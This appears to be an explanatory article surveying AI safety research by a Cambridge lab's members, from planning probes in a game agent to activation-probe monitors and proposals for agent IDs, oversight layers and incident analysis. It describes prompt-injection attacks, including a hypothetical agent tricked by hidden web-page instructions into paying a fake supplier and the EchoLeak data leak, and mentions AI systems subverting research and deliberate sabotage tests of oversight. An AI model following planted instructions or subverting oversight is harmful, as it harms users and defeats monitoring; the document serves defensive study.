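Siddiqui had earlier tried a way to examine training data that needs less computation. It sorts examples by type and does not estimate their influence. For *Metadata Archaeology* (2022), Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues prepared 250 images of each of several kinds, including typical, unusual, corrupted and mislabelled ones. They recorded the network's loss on every image throughout training, then classified each new image by the 20 prepared images with the most similar loss curves. The method was about 81.9% accurate for the four kinds that were easiest to separate, and about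 78% accurate when the team added two more. It cannot separate kinds of image that the network learns at the same pace.

Siddiqui later worked with Microsoft researchers to study the documents that a language model reads while it answers. Security systems often label data as trusted or untrusted, and the cautious rule is to mark an answer as untrusted if any document the model read for it was untrusted. Under that rule, a model that reads many sources would produce almost nothing usable.

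Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, check whether the trusted documents alone would support a model's answer nearly as well as the full set of documents does. If so, the system regenerates the answer from the trusted documents and marks it as trusted. In tests with AI agents, this gave a less restrictive label than a baseline method in more than 85% of cases. The method depends on the documents' initial labels being correct.

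### Plans inside a game-playing agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game without a built-in planning procedure or an explicit model of how the game works. Anwar and Krueger were co-authors, and the paper was another oral presentation at ICLR 2025.

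Earlier researchers had found that agents of this type do better when they get extra computing time before they move. Planning would explain this, but complicated rules of thumb might too. Bush and colleagues set a stricter test, in which a planning agent has to form possible sequences of actions, evaluate them by their predicted consequences and act on the result.

They trained probes to predict, for each square of the eight-by-eight board, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe was given only the 32 activations at that square in one of the network's three layers, yet did far better than a probe given the board itself.

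Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent seemed to build these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. It sometimes replaced a blocked route. When the researchers made it wait five steps, the plans they decoded became more accurate.

A network can carry information that it never uses, so the team also changed the activations to see whether the agent's behaviour would change accordingly. They designed 25 levels with a short and a long path for the agent, and 25 with a short and a long path for a box. They then rotated and reflected these to make 200 levels of each type. The agent normally chose the short path.

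Each probe had learned a vector, a list of 32 numbers, for each of its five answers. The team added the "never" vector to the activations for squares on the short path, and a direction vector to those where the long path began. If the agent used these activations as a plan, it should now take the long path.

It did so in 90.1% to 98.8% of the agent-path levels, depending on the layer. Random vectors of similar size worked about 30% of the time, though their results varied widely. Redirecting a box was harder. It worked 56.2% of the time in the first layer and 80.6% in the third, compared with 31.5% and 4.1% for random vectors. The third-layer result is especially strong evidence that the plans help cause the agent's actions.

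The plans also emerged during training at about the time the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, since it comes mainly from examples in which the agent replaced a bad route with a better one. The network's design made the plans easier to find, because its activations form a grid that matches the board. The team found signs of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man and in another type of network, but whether agents in general learn to plan this way is unknown.

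### Probes as safety monitors

Probes can also check a language model while people are using it. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, including Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and Krueger, trained probes to recognize conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on conversations generated by another language model and tested them on six outside datasets.

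The probes read activations that the model had already computed, so they needed about a million times less compute than a separate language model used as a monitor. They performed about as well as medium-sized monitors overall. But when the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest running a probe on every conversation and sending the uncertain cases to a larger model. The tests left out conversations whose stakes were ambiguous, so performance in ordinary use could be worse.

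Krasheninnikov lists workshop awards at ICML 2025 for this paper and the one on training order. He also lists *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models*, a 2024 study with Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and Krueger about bringing out abilities that a model does not normally show. Langosco worked on meta-models, neural networks that take another network's weights as input. In 2026, Anwar worked on ways to monitor the reasoning of AI models.

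## Work on AI governance and later careers

Alan Chan, the Mila student who had visited Cambridge, came to AI governance from mathematics and machine learning. AI governance is the study of the rules and institutions that might keep AI systems in check. In *Alan Chan on Agent Infrastructure*, a November 2024 interview with Daniel Filan, he said he had turned to governance about two years earlier and had spent the past year at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organisation.

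Chan's reasons follow on from the lab's technical work. He thought competition might lead developers to neglect safety measures, or the measures might fail in new situations, since nobody understands generalization very well. He therefore wanted safeguards in an agent's surroundings that would work even if the agent behaved badly, just as roads have roundabouts as well as trained drivers.

### What makes a system agentic

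Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, had already described the problem. Several of the lab's students were among the main writers, and Krueger helped set the direction. They treated agency as a matter of degree and identified four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: the system can achieve a goal without being told how.
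- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness: it acts as if it had been built to achieve a measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

Someone writing a literature review with a search engine has to choose the search terms, read the papers and combine the results, while a more agentic system could do all of this given only the topic. Chan and colleagues do not consider a factory robot agentic, even though it may run for a long time without an operator, because its actions affect only the product it is making.

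They anticipated the objection that calling software an agent excuses the people who made it. They replied that an agent's owner can be responsible for it, just as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They chose the word "agent" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization, which several of them had studied, were among their reasons for rejecting that view.

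They expected some harms to be slow and hard to see. They cited evidence that one rent-setting algorithm may have helped raise rents across the United States, although no individual rent decision would have looked serious. They also worried that institutions might gradually hand over decisions to AI systems, with no step large enough to cause alarm, or that the companies building these systems might gain control over much more of society.

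Another objection was that highly agentic systems were still far off. Chan and colleagues agreed that the technical obstacles were serious, and claimed only that larger models built with existing methods would probably be "appreciably more agentic". This claim proved cautious. By 2025, OpenAI's Operator could compare products and buy them through a web browser. In 2026, Singapore was preparing to give AI agents to around 150,000 public officers, as Thian reported in *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents*.

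### Three ways to keep track of an agent

Suppose the owner of a small business asks an AI agent to buy printer ink. The agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions, which lead it to send $4,000 to a fake supplier. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The owner sees only that the money is gone, and the payment looks ordinary to the bank.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assessed three measures that would help in such a case. Rajkumar and Krueger were co-authors.

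The first is an agent identifier, which would accompany the payment request and show the bank that the request came from an AI agent. It could also identify the particular agent and link to an "agent card" listing the agent's user, the company running it and what the agent is allowed to do. A bank could refuse requests without an identifier, or question a $4,000 payment by an agent that was supposed to buy ink.

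Real-time monitoring might stop the payment. The company running the agent would check its actions automatically and could pause any large payment until the user approved it, much as banks suspend accounts when they suspect fraud. Monitoring works best with clear rules, and a rule about large payments might well miss a fake supplier who asked for $40. The company would not have to keep a record of what the agent did, which makes monitoring more acceptable to businesses with secrets to protect.

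Afterwards, an investigator could use activity logs to work out whether the user, the agent or an attacker had chosen the supplier. The company's log could contain the web page with the hidden instructions and the agent's next steps, and the bank's log would show the payment. If the same supplier had cheated other people's agents, identifiers would help connect the cases.

These measures are easiest to apply when a company runs the agent, because the company can already see the agent's inputs and outputs. But people can also run agents themselves, on their own or rented computers. Chan and colleagues suggested that cloud companies could ask their largest customers to prove they had adopted such measures, and that banks and other services could turn away agents without identifiers. An agent might still avoid this by passing as a human on an ordinary website.

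### Privacy and power

If agents do people's shopping and banking, information about the agents is largely information about the people. Governments or the companies running the agents could use it for surveillance. Chan and colleagues argued that the amount of data collected should depend on the risk, and that each organisation should see only what it needs. A regulator might get totals, or records without names, and have to show a compelling need before seeing an identifiable person's records.

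The measures could also concentrate power. A handful of companies dominate cloud computing, so if they monitored their customers, they would monitor much of society. And if banks and shops accepted only agents from approved companies, people would have to use those companies even if those companies logged too much.

Chan and colleagues proposed starting with voluntary standards and free software that would let anyone add an identifier to an agent. Their model was Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that gives websites free security certificates. Identifiers could be compulsory only for the riskiest services, or courts could be more lenient with users who had followed the standards.

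The replies about privacy are more convincing than those about power. Chan and colleagues admitted that voluntary standards might not expose malicious users, but compulsory standards bring back the original problem. They wanted more research into the measures and did not call for immediate adoption.

### An ID for each running agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), co-authored by Anwar, Rajkumar and Krueger, worked out the first measure in more detail. The IDs apply to an instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's chat session. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently if an attacker has hijacked one of them, so the model's name would not be enough to investigate the ink purchase.

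In the simplest version, the ID is a code for the system followed by a code for the instance. It links to a description of the system, a database of past incidents and the IDs of any instances that created this one or were created by it. The bank also has to know that the ID is genuine. Chan and colleagues suggested encrypted connections to guard against an attacker altering the ID on its way to the bank, and digital signatures to guard against forgery. An attacker could also attach somebody else's ID to a different agent, and for this they suggested existing standards for tying information to a piece of content.

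The links between instances matter when one agent starts others. In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and it creates several sub-agents to make them. The phone company records each sub-agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The police might be able to trace the user through internet addresses alone, so Chan and colleagues claimed only that IDs could save time. A user could break the link by copying the contents of one session into a new one.

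The paper warns against using IDs as the only evidence, because a stolen ID could lead to a false accusation. It recommends limited experiments in high-stakes settings. For example, a payment service could limit how often agents without an ID make requests, but should still let them in.

Chan told Filan that IDs were a relatively easy win. Most people agreed that AI use should be transparent, and the European Union's AI Act already had a rule about telling people when they are dealing with an AI system. He was less sure that IDs would be useful. He liked that they could start as a bare identifier and carry more information if agents began to cause serious trouble. A switch that let someone shut down any agent by its ID would be harder to remove once it existed, and a government might misuse it.

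### Preventing and repairing the damage

Knowing who ran the agent does not recover the $4,000. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which Rajkumar also co-authored, looks more broadly at shared systems outside the agents that could identify them, shape their dealings with others, and detect and repair harm. It describes nine kinds of infrastructure, each of which could play some part in the ink purchase.

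| Infrastructure | What it does | Possible use in the ink purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Ties an agent to a person or company | Shows who is answerable for the agent |
| Certification | Backs up claims about an agent | An auditor confirms that nobody has hijacked it |
| Agent IDs | Identify one instance | Connect this payment with other incidents |
| Agent channels | Separate agents' traffic from people's | The bank suspends payments by agents only |
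| Oversight layers | Let someone step in | The owner rejects the payment |
| Communication between agents | Gives agents a shared way to exchange messages | Other agents get a warning about the web page |
| Commitment devices | Enforce agreements | A third party holds the money until the ink arrives |
| Incident reporting | Collects accounts of harm | An agent that spots the fake supplier reports it |
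| Rollbacks | Undo an action | The bank reverses the payment |

Oversight layers and rollbacks are useful even if few organisations adopt them. But IDs only help if other people's systems recognise them, and at least two parties have to use a shared way to communicate.

Sellers might resist rollbacks because they could no longer be sure a sale was final. Users might also supervise their agents less carefully if they knew someone else would fix the agents' mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggested making users pay an insurance premium or part of each loss.

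Certificates can mislead people. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did not check them at all. Benjamin Edelman found in 2009 that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

Bad infrastructure can also be hard to replace. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took it down worldwide, because the system that directs internet traffic cannot verify the routes that providers announce. Networks have been slow to adopt a safer version, and a poor standard for AI agents could last just as long.

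### Finding out why an agent failed

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrowed from aviation accident investigation and divided the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training data or the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent finds. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action, though the term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

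In the ink purchase, the system factor could be a missing filter for hidden instructions. The contextual factors would include the malicious page and perhaps an account with far more money than the job needed. The agent's cognitive error might be failing to recognise that the instructions did not come from its user. Each cause suggests a different remedy, so an investigator who stopped at "prompt injection" would miss some remedies.

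In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which the researchers called EchoLeak. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the published accounts whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a legitimate request or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. They wanted investigators to have access to the agent's activity logs, technical documents about the system, and details of the tools it used. The logs would include any reasoning the model wrote out, although this does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

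This again conflicts with privacy. At the time, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers opt out of all storage, which could make a full investigation impossible. Ezell and colleagues recommended keeping complete logs for a set period, and for longer when the work is riskier, such as financial decisions.

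### Measuring automated AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed ways to track how much of a company's AI research is done by AI agents and whether people can still oversee it. Benchmarks measure what a model can do in a test, but they may not show either of these things. The proposed metrics include the share of research spending that goes on capital, how researchers spend their time, and how often AI systems subvert the work. Chan and colleagues also proposed instructing an AI system to sabotage experiments, to see whether the company's oversight would catch it.

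Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported some measures of this kind, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), including researchers' productivity and, in OpenAI's case, how often people had to intervene in tasks of different lengths. Neither company has said what level would make it limit automation, and Chan and colleagues did not set a clear threshold either. Without one, a company can report that its oversight is getting worse and change nothing.

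### How far the proposals have got

Parts of Chan's plans for agents now exist in some form. Thian reported that Singapore's government technology agency was developing a registry of who owns each of its AI agents and what the agent does. *AICID* (2026) describes a working prototype that gives AI contributors to scientific papers a permanent identifier, linked to the underlying model and a human operator. These projects may owe little to Chan's papers, since any organisation with many agents would want to know who was responsible for them.

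Tracing an agent whose owner does not cooperate is still a research problem. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a method in which an investigator plants distinctive text where the agent will read it, and the agent's provider searches its records for that text. The method does not require every agent to register in advance.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites the 2025 infrastructure paper and describes such infrastructure as increasingly important. It describes the tools for detecting and remedying harm as less mature. Mila lists the consensus among Chan's publications, so this support is not fully independent.

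### An agenda for language model safety

Anwar led a much broader project, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), which had 42 authors and was more than 150 pages long. Anwar's homepage describes it as a research agenda with 18 challenges and more than 200 concrete research questions.

The challenges fall into three categories. The first is the scientific understanding of language models, where the lab's research on training data would fit. The second is the methods for developing and deploying them, which would include the lab's work on reward models. The third is sociotechnical challenges, which concern the models' place in society and are closest to Chan's research.

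Langosco and Krueger co-authored the paper, which Mila also lists among Chan's publications. Most of the other authors came from outside the lab. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper and gave it a survey certification.

### Where they went

In the November 2024 interview, Chan said he expected to defend his thesis within a few months. He has since finished his doctorate at Mila, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. GovAI listed him as a senior research fellow in November 2026. His newer work there includes papers on labelling agents' activity under the EU's AI Act and on government services that face large numbers of requests from agents.

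The ERA Fellowship, an AI safety research programme, listed Fazl Barez in its *2024 Mentors* as a research fellow at Oxford affiliated with KASL. By December 2026 he was a senior researcher leading Oxford's Technical Safety and Governance Lab, according to his university profile. He also teaches courses on AI safety and interpretability.

Three of the Cambridge students were still working on their doctorates in early 2026. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and Bruno Mlodozeniec were doctoral students in January, according to their homepages, and Mlodozeniec by then had a third supervisor, Bernhard Schölkopf. In April, Anwar was in his final year and was asking for suggestions on what to do next.

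Langosco's latest dated post is his doctoral place at Cambridge, given in the ERA Fellowship's 2023 list of mentors. Rajkumar still listed Cambridge as an affiliation on the infrastructure paper in January 2025. Siddiqui was also a Cambridge doctoral student, and his 2024 paper with Microsoft researchers does not show that he took a job at the company. Egor Krasheninnikov's part in the 2024 paper on reliable sources does not establish where he worked.

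Robert Kirk, who co-wrote the lab's paper on reward model ensembles, was a collaborator rather than an alumnus. In 2024, the ERA Fellowship listed him as a doctoral student at University College London and a research scientist at the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute.
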